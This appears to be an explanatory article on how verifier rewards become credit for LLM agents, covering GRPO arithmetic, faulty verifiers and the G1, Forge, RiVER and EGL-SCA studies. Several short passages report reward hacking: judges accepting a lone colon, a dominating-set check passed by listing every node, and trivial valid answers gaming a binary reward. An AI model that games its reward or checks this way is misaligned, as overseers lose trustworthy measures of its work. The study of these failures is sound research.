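# Verifier-based rewards for LLM agents: how credit assignment works with exact checks and degrades without them

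## How a verifier's verdict becomes credit for an agent's actions

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task by taking an action, such as running a command, querying a database or editing a file, receiving the result, and repeating this until it stops or runs out of turns. Developers often improve agents with a verifier, which is any program or model that scores an agent's output or actions. A programmatic verifier is ordinary code, such as an answer checker, a solver, a test suite or a comparison of two databases. A learned verifier is a trained model. The usual example is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. The judge often uses a rubric, which is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that it marks as met or not met.

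Before a verifier's verdict can change an agent, a person or a formula has to decide which actions or components were responsible for the success or failure. Researchers call this credit assignment. On a graph problem, an exact program can check the answer and sometimes every move towards it. No such program exists for a medical consultation or a long research report, so developers use partial tests, judges and rubrics instead, and the quality of the credit is limited by what these can detect. Most published training experiments use small open models, so their scores show what a method changed but show little about how good the best current systems are.

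### One attempt, one score

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is the policy, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one complete attempt at a task. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, describe the loop for agents that fix software or answer research questions. At each turn, the policy receives the task and all earlier observations and actions, then samples a new action, and the environment returns a new observation. When the attempt ends, the trajectory gets a reward of 1 or 0. On their software tasks, attempts by the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 83.7 turns.

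An outcome reward is a single score given after the whole attempt. Training on scores from a programmatic verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

An outcome reward can leave out much of what an agent did. In one failed attempt that Hou and colleagues describe, the agent had to fix a division-by-zero error in the Python library Dask that occurred when a user saved an empty array. The agent reproduced the error and found the shared function that handles writing, but its change fixed only the reported example. Its code passed 471 existing tests and one of the two tests specific to the issue. Because it failed the other, the agent received a reward of 0, the same as an agent that did nothing.

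A process reward instead scores an individual step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, an early comparison from 2022, favours outcome feedback, as a rule of thumb, where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere. In its experiments, outcome feedback was enough to get final answers right with relatively few human labels, but getting the reasoning steps right as well required process feedback or an approximation of it. Process feedback depends on a person or system that can score a step, which for many agent tasks is harder than scoring the result.

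### Two senses of credit assignment

"Credit assignment" has two different meanings. In the numerical sense, it means giving each action a number that the training algorithm uses to decide how strongly to reinforce or discourage that action. In the diagnostic sense, it means identifying which part of the agent needs repair. *EGL-SCA* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the diagnostic sense, for an agent that solves graph problems stated in plain language. If the agent misread the problem, its instructions need repair, but if it read the problem correctly and a software tool then computed the wrong thing, the tool needs repair.

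Numerical credit can be wrong about a particular action and still be useful, because training averages over thousands of attempts. But a diagnosis typically leads to a single edit, so acting on a wrong one means rewriting something that was fine.

Diagnosis from a transcript alone is hard. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defined automated failure attribution as identifying the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run by several cooperating agents. It tested giving an LLM the whole log at once, giving it the log step by step, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, reran the task with recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Prompted directly, these models identified the right step in 43–52%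 of short transcripts, which average 9 steps, and in 25–39% of long ones, which average 29. These rates are far above chance but well below what one would want before editing an agent automatically. The percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 transcripts, so the ranking among the models means little.

Some of the weakness comes from the difficulty of getting the answer out of the model. For one small open model, the best prompt found the failing step in 14% of the short transcripts, while a simple classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on the model's internal activations found it in 48%. But training the classifier required transcripts with the failing step already marked. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that such labels are costly and often ambiguous, because finding the decisive step can take expertise in the subject.

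### GRPO: scoring an attempt against its siblings

Much current work turns outcome rewards into numerical credit with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced while training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. The older algorithm PPO trains a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward still to come, and measures actual rewards against that prediction. GRPO drops the second model. The policy attempts the same task G times, the verifier scores every attempt, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i, which says how much better it scored than its group, is

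A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

where R_i is the reward of attempt i and std is the standard deviation.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update therefore raises the probability of every action in the two successes, including blunders the agent recovered from, and lowers the probability of every action in the six failures, including the good ones.

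GRPO can partly separate good actions from bad because the pushes add up across the group. If all eight attempts open with the same action, the pushes on it cancel (2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is zero, up to rounding), ignoring a correction for attempt length. If the two successes and three of the six failures open with one action, and the other three failures open with another, the net push is about +1.73 on the first action and −1.73 on the second. GRPO has no other way to tell actions apart, so an action gets credit only by appearing more often in successful attempts.

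The sizes change with the number of successes:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

The last column has a meaning of its own. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards the update from one group equals the standard deviation multiplied by a direction, namely the average push towards the successes minus the average push towards the failures. With k successes the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. It peaks when the group splits evenly and is zero when the group is unanimous. (The result covers the first update on fresh attempts, before the limits that GRPO places on how far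 the policy may move.)

When every attempt in a group fails, or every attempt succeeds, the reward produces no update, because each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The missing update matters little when every attempt succeeds, since the policy can already do the task, but it matters more when every attempt fails, because such groups usually come from the tasks we want the agent to learn. The Dask attempt was in an all-fail group, so its useful early steps received no credit.

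Unanimous groups, in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, are common. If the policy succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, a group of G attempts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight are unanimous. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded solve rates for the model Llama-3.1-8B, and found that 44% of groups of eight would yield no update. With groups of 64, 17% still would yield none. The pattern is similar for agents. Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, ran 100 groups of eight attempts with a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Every attempt failed in 25 groups, every attempt succeeded in 14, and the other 61 were mixed. Unanimous groups also make the overall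 update smaller, because their attempts have zero advantage but still count in the average over the training batch. If they make up half the attempts in a batch, the update is half the size it would otherwise be.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects to two divisions in GRPO. The first is by response length, which gives a token in a long failed attempt a smaller penalty than a token in a short one and may encourage longer wrong answers. The second is by the standard deviation, which gives very easy and very hard problems extra weight. A variant named Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, so the advantages in the eight-attempt example become +0.75 and −0.25. This doesn't solve the main difficulty for agents, because every action in an attempt still shares one advantage.

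*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version with process rewards. A learned verifier scores each reasoning step, the algorithm normalises those scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the scores from its own step onwards. Suppose three steps have normalised scores of +1, −2 and +0.5. Tokens in the first step get −0.5, those in the second −1.5 and those in the third +0.5. Credit now differs between steps of the same attempt, and the worst step gets the largest penalty. The first step gets a negative advantage despite its good score because its sum includes the second step's −2.

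### Why long tasks are hard

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, defines an action's credit as the difference in average reward between taking that action and taking an alternative from the same situation, with the task finished from there in both cases. This difference depends on the alternative chosen and on the policy that finishes the task, so an action has no single true credit. Ordinary GRPO never restores the earlier situation to compare actions, so it has to estimate the difference from whole attempts that also vary in many other ways.

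A small calculation gives a feel for the problem. It is an illustration and does not describe any actual training run. Suppose one action raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, and compare n attempts that contain it with n attempts that do not. The gap between the two observed success rates has a standard error of about √(2p(1 − p)/n), where p is the success rate, roughly 0.5. For the standard error to shrink to the size of the real effect, d = 0.02, n has to reach

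2p(1 − p)/d² = 0.5/0.0004 = 1,250.

That means 1,250 attempts with the action and 1,250 without, and the effect then equals only one standard error, which is weak evidence. Reaching two standard errors would take 5,000 of each. In a single group of eight attempts, split four and four, the standard error is about 35 percentage points, while the effect is 2 points. A decisive action that raised success from 50% to 90% would need only about three attempts with it and three without for the effect to equal one standard error.

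The calculation is somewhat too pessimistic, because training doesn't need to establish the worth of each action separately. Small, noisy updates accumulate, and similar actions recur across many tasks. But the problem grows with length, because a longer attempt usually contains more actions that each matter a little. Zhang puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, and notes that a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. The survey estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than in a single turn. This estimate comes from a scaling argument in which the variance of the update grows in proportion to the number of actions. If noise were measured by standard deviation instead, the same argument would give a factor of ten.

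*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcome rewards is statistically no harder than learning from process rewards, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, provided the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. If that is right, any large gap between the two in practice comes from the algorithms. Both qualifications matter for agents, however. A factor that grows with the square of the length is 100 at ten steps and 10,000 at a hundred, and a policy that fails every attempt at a task has not produced the behaviour that the data need to cover. The paper also shows that a policy's advantage function, which measures how much a step changes the expected final result, can serve as an ideal process reward. An exact outcome check plus the ability to rerun the task from the middle can therefore replace a step-by-step verifier, but this requires many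 more attempts. Several methods partly achieve this with fewer attempts by comparing those that pass through similar situations.

### When the verdict is wrong

All of this assumes the verdict is correct. A verifier gives a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a correct one. The designer's intent determines what counts as correct, so if the designer wanted sound reasoning, accepting a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

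Such errors directly change the advantages. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the six failures in the group of eight, that attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and each real success drops from +1.73 to +1.29. If it rejects one of the two real successes, that attempt's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, and the agent learns to avoid something that worked.

Error rates alone do not determine how much harm a faulty verifier causes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty verifiers in RLVR, and its distinctions suggest four questions to ask about any verifier that rewards an agent.

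1. What does it compare the output with? It may have a reference answer, a set of tests to run, the formal constraints of a problem or a target database. It may have only a rubric, or a judge's general impression, and some training schemes dispense with an outside reference altogether and reward agreement with the policy's own majority answer.

2. Does it judge steps, or only the outcome? A verifier that can check each move supplies much of the credit directly. With an outcome check, the training algorithm has to infer it by comparing attempts.

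3. Which way does it err? A checker that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Test suites more often accept programs that are wrong, because no test happens to cover the fault. LLM judges also lean towards accepting, though with exceptions, and Gupta and Joshi find that the direction depends more on what a checker tests, and on who built it, than on the family it belongs to.

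4. Can the policy learn to trigger its errors? Some errors strike at random, and the policy can do nothing to bring them about. Others depend on a feature of the output that the policy can learn to produce. Researchers have found LLM judges that approve a response consisting of a single colon. A policy that comes across such an opening can raise its measured reward without doing the intended task any better, which is known as reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi conclude that this matters more for the result of training than how often the verifier is wrong.

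## Exact answer checks on graph and optimization problems: G1 and Forge

Verifier errors are easy to avoid on problems about graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, like cities joined by roads. A program can generate as many problems as training requires, without human labelling. It can compute each solution with a known algorithm, or choose a solution first and build the problem around it, and the solution stays hidden from the model. A few lines of code can then check the model's proposed path, or its colouring in which neighbouring nodes must differ, often far faster than any known method could find one.

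The G1 and Forge projects trained small open models with exact answer checks. In both, each attempt is a single written answer, so they show what a model can learn from exact verdicts without the difficulties of long agent tasks.

### Checking a path and finding one

A Hamiltonian path visits every node of a graph exactly once. For example, in a graph with six nodes and the edges 1–2, 1–4, 2–3, 2–5, 3–6, 4–5 and 5–6, a model might propose the path 1, 4, 5, 2, 3, 6. The verifier confirms that each node appears once, then looks up the edges 1–4, 4–5, 5–2, 2–3 and 3–6. All five exist, so the path is correct. If the model proposes 4, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, every node still appears once, but the edge 3–5 doesn't exist. The check locates this mistake, but an outcome reward reflects only whether the whole path is correct.

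With 35 nodes, the verifier needs 34 edge lookups, while the nodes can be ordered in about 10^40 ways. Good algorithms search far fewer orders, but every known algorithm for general graphs takes time that grows exponentially with the number of nodes in the worst case.

Hamiltonian paths can be much easier to find in particular kinds of graph. The Hamiltonian-path questions in G1 use tournaments, which are directed graphs with exactly one edge between each pair of nodes. A tournament always has a Hamiltonian path, and a simple program can build one by inserting the nodes one at a time. These questions are still among the hardest in the collection for language models.

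### A valid answer may not be the best one

Many graph problems require the best solution, not just any solution. A solution is feasible if it satisfies all the constraints, and optimal if no other feasible solution scores better. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions Can Improve LLMs* that a program can typically check feasibility and compute the score quickly even when finding an optimum is intractable.

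The travelling salesman problem, for example, asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A program can check that a tour is feasible by confirming that it visits each city once and returns to the start, and can find its length by adding up the distances. Checking that the tour is optimal requires showing that no shorter one exists, and nobody knows a quick way to do this in general. The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast exact algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

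It's easy to mistake a feasible answer for an optimal one. In *Forge*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) illustrate the knapsack problem with a bag that can hold a weight of 20 and four items with weights 3, 4, 7 and 8 and values 4, 5, 10 and 11. They give the first, third and fourth items as an optimal choice, with a weight of 18 and a value of 25. But the last three items also fit, with a weight of 19 and a value of 26. Anyone can try all 16 combinations of four items, but the Forge test instances have 55 to 80 items.

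Planting a solution doesn't guarantee that it is the best one. If a generator hides a group of six mutually connected nodes in a graph and then adds random edges, those edges may create a group of seven. Exact solvers can often prove optimality at the sizes used in these experiments, though their running time can increase sharply on larger instances. A faster option is to compare the model's answer with the output of a heuristic, a method that usually finds good solutions but doesn't guarantee the best. The feasibility check is still exact, but the accuracy of the quality score depends on how good the heuristic's solution is.

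### G1: fifty tasks and three kinds of check

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G1*, trained versions of the model Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters on 50 graph tasks, from counting nodes to finding a minimum vertex cover (the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge). They cut graphs of 5 to 35 nodes out of real networks and wrote each one as a list of edges. There were 2,000 training questions per task, or 100,000 in all, and another 5,000 for testing. NetworkX, a standard Python library for graphs, computed the reference answers. The reward depends on the kind of answer:

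- If the answer is a single value, the reward is 1 when it equals the reference and 0 otherwise. The comparison is numerical, so 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal.
- If the answer is a set with one correct version, such as the neighbours that two nodes share, the reward is the Jaccard index, the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. If the correct set is {3, 10} and the model answers {3, 7, 10}, it receives 2/3.
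- If many answers are correct, as with Hamiltonian paths, a program checks the proposed answer directly.

Even an exact check enforces only the task as written. One task is to find a dominating set, which is a set of nodes such that every other node is next to one of them. The set doesn't have to be small. The 7B model's accuracy on this task rose from 27% to 99%. If the checker applies only the definition in the question, a model could pass every time by listing all the nodes.

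Training used GRPO with groups of five attempts. Average accuracy of the 7B model rose from 32.06% to 66.16%, with large differences between levels of difficulty:

| 7B model, accuracy in % | Easy | Medium | Hard | Challenging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.4 | 42.6 | 18.9 | 3.3 | 32.1 |
| Supervised, answers only | 73.6 | 75.9 | 39.1 | 10.7 | 51.8 |
| Supervised, worked solutions | 72.6 | 75.7 | 38.5 | 11.0 | 51.3 |
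| G1 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 50.4 | 23.6 | 66.2 |

So an exact verifier did not make the hardest tasks nearly as learnable as the easier ones. Guo and colleagues assigned the difficulty levels partly by how well existing models performed, and several of the Challenging tasks, such as maximum flow, have fast standard algorithms. When a model carries out such an algorithm in text, one mistake usually makes the answer wrong.

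Supervised training on answers alone, without reasoning, produced more than half of G1's total gain. For the 3B model, it even beat reinforcement learning on the two hardest levels, scoring 43.7% against 41.3% on Hard tasks and 14.4% against 7.6% on Challenging ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having 100,000 questions with correct answers. The programs that compute the reference answers also make this dataset possible.

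Guo and colleagues suspected that the easy tasks, where successes are common, were dominating the updates. They trained another 3B model only on Hard and Challenging tasks, and it reached 48.5% on Hard and 17.4% on Challenging. This supports their explanation but doesn't isolate the effect of removing the easier tasks, because they also raised the group size from 5 to 16 and doubled the maximum response length. The warmed-up 3B model started at 4.6% on Challenging tasks. At that rate, every attempt fails in 79% of groups of five but in only 47% of groups of sixteen, so with a right-or-wrong reward, the larger groups alone would have produced many more useful updates.

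They also tried multiplying the rewards by a factor that increased from 0.2 on Easy tasks to 0.8 on Challenging ones, and the Challenging score rose from 7.6% to 11.7%. By the GRPO formula, this should have had no effect, because all the attempts in a group answer the same question, so the factor scales the numerator and the standard deviation equally and cancels out. Either the code differs from the formula or the gain is mostly variation between training runs.

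All-fail groups are also the reason for the supervised warm-up. On tasks such as matching the nodes of two identical graphs with different labels, the untrained model almost never succeeded, so GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. Because the verifier can only check solutions, Guo and colleagues used a stronger 32-billion-parameter model to generate the first correct ones. It attempted 100 questions per task, eight times each, and the verifier filtered out the incorrect solutions. The small models trained on the remaining solutions, about 4,500 in total, before reinforcement learning. For the 7B model, the warm-up raised the final Challenging score from 13.7% to 23.6%, while the Easy score was slightly higher without it (96.9% against 95.1%).

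On the shortest-path task, training with outcome rewards changed which methods the models used. The untrained 3B model often tried Dijkstra's algorithm, which handles edges of different lengths but requires the model to keep an updated table of distances. It made mistakes in the table, and this was its least accurate method. After training, the models mostly switched to breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards one edge at a time, or to informal tracing of routes. The rewards did not depend on the method, but the models got more right answers with procedures they could carry out reliably. Breadth-first search can give wrong answers when edges have different lengths, so the reward favoured the method that worked most often for this model on these graphs.

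### Forge: paying for quality as well as validity

Forge covers ten NP-hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem, knapsack, graph colouring and meeting scheduling. Each has an instance generator, a feasibility checker and a heuristic solver. For the travelling salesman problem, the solver builds a tour by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited city, then swaps pairs of connections for as long as this shortens the tour.

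The total reward is R = R_format + R_feasibility. The format part is +1 if the response has the required layout and −1 if not. The feasibility part is −1.5 if the solution breaks a constraint. Otherwise it is a quality ratio:

- heuristic's value / model's value, when smaller is better
- model's value / heuristic's value, when larger is better

If the heuristic finds a tour of length 100 and the model finds one of length 125, the quality ratio is 100/125 = 0.8, and a correct layout adds 1, for a total of 1.8. A tour that skips a city gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, however short it is. Li and colleagues describe the ratio as lying between 0 and 1, but a model that beat the heuristic would get a ratio above 1 unless the code caps it.

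How an attempt's reward affects training depends on the other attempts in its group. Suppose four attempts give tours of length 125, 160, 200 and 250. With the heuristic at 100, their rewards are 1.8, 1.625, 1.5 and 1.4, and their GRPO advantages are about +1.46, +0.29, −0.54 and −1.21. A binary reward for validity would give all four the same score and produce no update. If the longest tour is replaced with an infeasible one, the advantages become +0.74, +0.56, +0.42 and −1.72, so all the valid tours are reinforced and the differences between them shrink. The model therefore learns mainly to avoid invalid answers while these are common, and learns to improve its solutions once they are rare.

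The trained model, based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, gave valid solutions to 93.1% of 1,000 test instances, up from 29.6%. Its quality ratio was 46.6%, up from 14.6%. Invalid answers count as zero in this ratio, so the valid answers alone averaged 46.6/93.1, or about 50% of the heuristic's quality. Before training the figure was 14.6/29.6, or about 49%. Training made valid answers three times as common but left their average quality almost unchanged. Dividing the two published figures for each category gives a more detailed picture:

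| Category (number of problems) | Valid before | Valid after | Quality of valid answers before | Quality of valid answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph clustering (3) | 11.0% | 89.7% | 28% | 31% |
| Scheduling (1) | 40.0% | 85.0% | 50% | 51% |
| Partitioning (1) | 67.0% | 99.0% | 51% | 54% |
| Subset selection (3) | 26.7% | 93.7% | 57% | 84% |
| Path planning (2) | 3.5% | 98.2% | 29% | 29% |

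Only subset selection shows a clear improvement in quality. The "before" figure for path planning is very rough because it rests on about seven valid answers. In a separate experiment on the travelling salesman problem alone, the best model gave a valid tour every time, but its quality ratio was 29%, meaning its tours were about three and a half times as long as the heuristic's. Li and colleagues call a route three times longer than necessary "functionally useless".

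Graded rewards did improve answer quality, however. With a binary reward for validity, 86.6% of answers were valid but the quality ratio was only 17.8%, against 46.6% with the graded reward. Valid answers from the binary run averaged about 21% of the heuristic's quality. Many of these problems have trivial feasible answers. When every city connects to every other, listing the cities in numerical order is a valid tour, and giving each node its own colour is a valid colouring. A binary reward gives such answers full credit, and Li and colleagues report that it led to reward hacking early in training. The graded reward may have helped mainly by discouraging these answers.

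For comparison, Li and colleagues used supervised training on the same base model, with 10,000 solutions from a much larger model, keeping only those with at least half the heuristic's quality. The supervised model's answers were valid 56.8% of the time, but its quality ratio of 43.0% was close to that of the reinforcement-trained model because its valid answers averaged about 76%. On these tasks, supervised training led to more constraint violations than reinforcement learning, but to better solutions when the constraints were met.

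Training also worked better when each of its three stages went from easy to hard instances, which makes it less likely that every attempt in an early group fails. Compared with the same GRPO training without this curriculum, valid answers rose from 80.8% to 93.1% and quality from 37.4% to 46.6%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, valid answers rose from 36.2% to 78.6% and quality from 17.8% to 48.4%. Quality among this model's valid answers also rose, from about 49% to 62%.

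DeepSeek-V3.1-Thinking, a much larger model from 2025, scored 88.8% on validity and 79.9% on quality without any Forge training. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives GPT-4o the untrained base model's scores of 29.6% and 14.6%, while the results table lists GPT-4o at 62.1% and 36.2%. *NP-Engine* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same project, reports the same table entries and the same 93.1% and 46.6% for the trained model, so the two papers count as one result.

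### What exploration adds, and what happens to diversity

Both projects found that reinforcement learning did something that supervised training did not. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain part of this in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, using a simple planning task. A language model receives a start node and a target node in a fixed directed graph and must output a path between them, one node at a time. It never sees the graph, only example paths. The analysis assumes that the model chooses each next node based only on the target and the current node.

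Under this assumption, supervised training ends up copying frequencies. If N(i, j, k) is the number of times that the training paths to target i go from node j to node k, the model learns

P(next node is k) = N(i, j, k) / (sum of N(i, j, k′) over all next nodes k′).

Suppose the training paths to node 9 went from node 4 to node 7 eight times and to node 5 twice. From node 4, with node 9 as the target, the model will choose node 7 in 80% of cases. If no training path to node 9 passed through node 4, the formula doesn't predict the model's choice there. Other examples may show that 4 leads to 7 and that 7 leads to 9, but training does not push the model to combine those two facts.

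GRPO is a policy gradient method. Wang and colleagues prove that with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise, the basic policy gradient method has the same loss as supervised training on the correct paths the model has just sampled. The advantage over supervised training on the original data therefore has to come from exploration. The model samples correct paths that were not in that data, the verifier identifies them, and they become new training examples.

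An experiment with a one-layer transformer on a 100-node graph matched this. After initial supervised training, further supervised training on the old paths lowered the model's accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while policy gradient training from the same starting point raised it.

Training with this reward reduces the diversity of the model's paths. Suppose two next nodes are equally good and the model chooses each half the time. Whenever it samples one and succeeds, the update makes that choice more likely. These updates balance out on average, but by chance one node comes up more often, and nothing in the training restores even probabilities. Wang and colleagues prove that, in expectation, the model's choices never get closer to an even spread over the valid next nodes, even after it answers every training question correctly. In the experiment, the model ended with a single path for each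 pair of nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs began to fall.

The proof covers the basic method, which rewards every success. GRPO makes no update when all the attempts in a group succeed, so this drift should stop once the model solves a task every time. It can still occur earlier, while some attempts in a group succeed and others fail.

A common remedy is a KL penalty, which charges the model for moving away from its starting point. At the resulting balance, the probability of a next node k is either zero or proportional to

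(starting probability of k) × exp(p_k / λ),

where p_k is the chance that choosing k leads to a valid path and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model chose one good node 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and both lead to the target equally often, the ratio stays at 12 to 1. The rarer option survives, but so does the starting model's bias against it, and in the experiments stronger penalties meant more diverse paths and lower training accuracy.

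Wang and colleagues also studied Q-learning, in which the model learns to predict the future reward of each action. With only an outcome reward, it failed almost completely. With a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for every step along a nonexistent edge, it learned the structure of the graph and gave all valid next nodes similar scores, which kept its paths diverse. The models were tiny, so the results are more useful for explaining what can go wrong in large language models than for predicting how much will.

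### Training without a known optimum

Forge needs a heuristic solver for every problem, but good solvers aren't available for many practical problems. Lin and colleagues avoid this requirement by comparing a model's attempts only with one another. They trained on 12 tasks from the AtCoder Heuristic Contests, programming competitions with open-ended optimization problems that have no known best answer. The model writes 16 programs for a task, and each program runs on the same 10 hidden instances. An official evaluator rejects invalid outputs and scores the rest.

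Raw scores work poorly as rewards when instances have different scales. Suppose program A scores 9,000, 10 and 20 on three instances, and program B scores 8,000, 60 and 50. B is much better on two of the three, but A has the higher average because scores on the first instance are so much larger. Forge largely removes this problem by dividing by the heuristic's value, but this requires a heuristic.

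Training can also lose useful diversity when a mediocre approach appears more often than a better one. If the best program in a group appears once with an advantage of 2, and ten variants of a mediocre program each have an advantage of 0.3, the mediocre variants' advantages add up to 3. The update may then favour the common approach over the rare, better one.

The method, called RiVER, ranks the 16 programs separately on each instance. An invalid program gets −1 and the best program gets +1. The other valid programs get between +0.5 for second place and −0.5 for the lowest places. Programs that tie share an average rank, so two identical winners get +0.5 each instead of +1. RiVER uses each program's average score over the 10 instances directly as its advantage.

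Lin and colleagues tested the trained models on ALE-Bench, a set of earlier AtCoder contests that did not overlap with the training tasks. Qwen3-8B's rating rose from 845 to 987, and GLM-Z1-9B's from 805 to 962. When trained on raw scores, the models reached only 903 and 886. With ranking and evenly spaced rewards, they reached 960 and 931, so most of the gain over raw scores came from ranking and the rest from the extra reward for the winner. Even with the highest ratings, both models were in roughly the bottom quarter of human contestants.

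On one task that involved connecting groups of points, the untrained models grouped the points by index number, largely without using their positions. After RiVER training, the programs built each group by repeatedly adding the nearest remaining point. The evaluator had no reference solution showing this method and only ranked the programs by how well they connected the points. Because the best of 16 poor programs gets the same +1 as the best of 16 excellent ones, this kind of training depends on the model occasionally producing a better program than it usually does.

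## Using verifier evidence to decide what to repair: the EGL-SCA graph agent

G1 and Forge trained models to work out each graph problem in text. EGL-SCA, an agent that Yuan and colleagues published in May 2026, instead writes programs to do the computation and keeps them for later problems. Its training changes the agent's written instructions and collection of tools, but not the language model's weights. After each failure, the system uses the verifier's evidence to decide whether to edit the instructions or the tools.

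### One attempt, and three ways to get it wrong

Each training problem starts out as data. A generator builds a graph, a question about it and sometimes constraints. A reference algorithm computes the answer, and a set of fixed rules turns the problem into prose. The agent sees only the prose, and an attempt then has four steps:

1. The agent parses the text into a structured record of the graph, the question and the constraints.
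2. It searches its toolbox for a suitable program, or writes one if it finds none.
3. It runs the program on the record.
4. The verifier checks the result against the hidden data.

Consider a small invented problem. One-way roads lead from A to B (4 km), from B to C (3 km) and from A to C (9 km). The road from B to C is closed, and the task is to find the length of the shortest open route from A to C. The correct answer is 9, but the agent answers 7, the length of the closed route through B. Any of three faults could explain this:

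- The agent left the closure out of its record.
- The record was correct, but the agent picked a general shortest-path program that doesn't handle closures, although the toolbox also had one that does. (The finished EGL-SCA toolbox does contain both kinds.)
- The agent picked the right program, but its code ignores the list of closed roads.

An outcome check shows only that 7 is not 9, but each fault needs a different repair.

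### The routing rule

EGL-SCA checks the stages in order and blames the earliest one that clearly failed.

| Evidence | Blame | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent answered directly, or ran a program without a complete record | Instructions: procedure | Edit the rules on what to do before running a program |
| The record differs from the true graph or question | Instructions: parsing | Edit the parsing rules |
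| A suitable tool existed, but the agent chose another | Tool choice | Edit the search query or the compatibility rule |
| A suitable tool ran, but the answer is wrong | Tool logic | Fix the program or write a new one |
| The answer is right, or the evidence is unclear | Nothing | None |

The order matters because a correct program gives a wrong answer when it runs on the wrong graph. If the record and the program are both faulty, the agent follows the rule by repairing the parsing first and leaving the program's fault for a later attempt.

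A new or repaired program enters the toolbox only if it passes the verifier. The system tests instruction edits more slowly, by keeping several versions of the agent and comparing them every 38 episodes on success, generality, economy, and how reliably they follow the required procedure.

In the first episode of the training log, the agent was given an easy travelling salesman problem. It answered directly, without recording the nodes, the edges or the starting point, and the rule assigned the failure to the procedure. Training rotates through the problem families, so the next travelling salesman problem came in episode 20. The agent parsed that problem and wrote a solver that passed, which it reused in episodes 39, 58 and 77. By the end of training, the instructions had gained three rules, two of which require a complete record before any program runs.

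A missing record is about the easiest fault to diagnose, but other diagnoses can be debatable even when the verifier has all the reference data. In episode 91, the agent faced a message-passing problem, in which each node repeatedly updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. The record had a valid structure, but the chosen program returned the wrong numbers, and the system attributed the failure to the tool choice. The finished toolbox has only one program for such problems, so it is unclear which tool the agent should have chosen instead. The third rule added to the instructions is to copy the starting numbers exactly, which suggests that parsing caused at least some of these failures.

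### How much the routing contributes

Yuan and colleagues trained the agent on 19 families of graph problems, using GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. They planned 300 episodes of up to two attempts each but excluded three because of infrastructure failures. They then froze the instructions and the toolbox and tested the agent on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks: GraphInstruct, NLGraph, GraphArena and G-Real. During these tests the agent had one attempt per problem and could not add tools, so the routing rule affected the scores only through what it had changed in training.

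The table compares the full system with versions that each lack one component, and with AgentSquare, an existing method that searches for a good combination of agent modules. AgentSquare had a fixed toolbox in this comparison.

| System | Average success | G-Real |
|---|---|---|
| Full EGL-SCA | 92.0% | 79.5% |
| Without routing | 89.5% | 78.0% |
| Without toolbox growth | 87.6% | 69.5% |
| Without instruction changes | 86.0% | 76.0% |
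| Without tools | 38.0% | 3.0% |
| AgentSquare | 87.8% | 100% |

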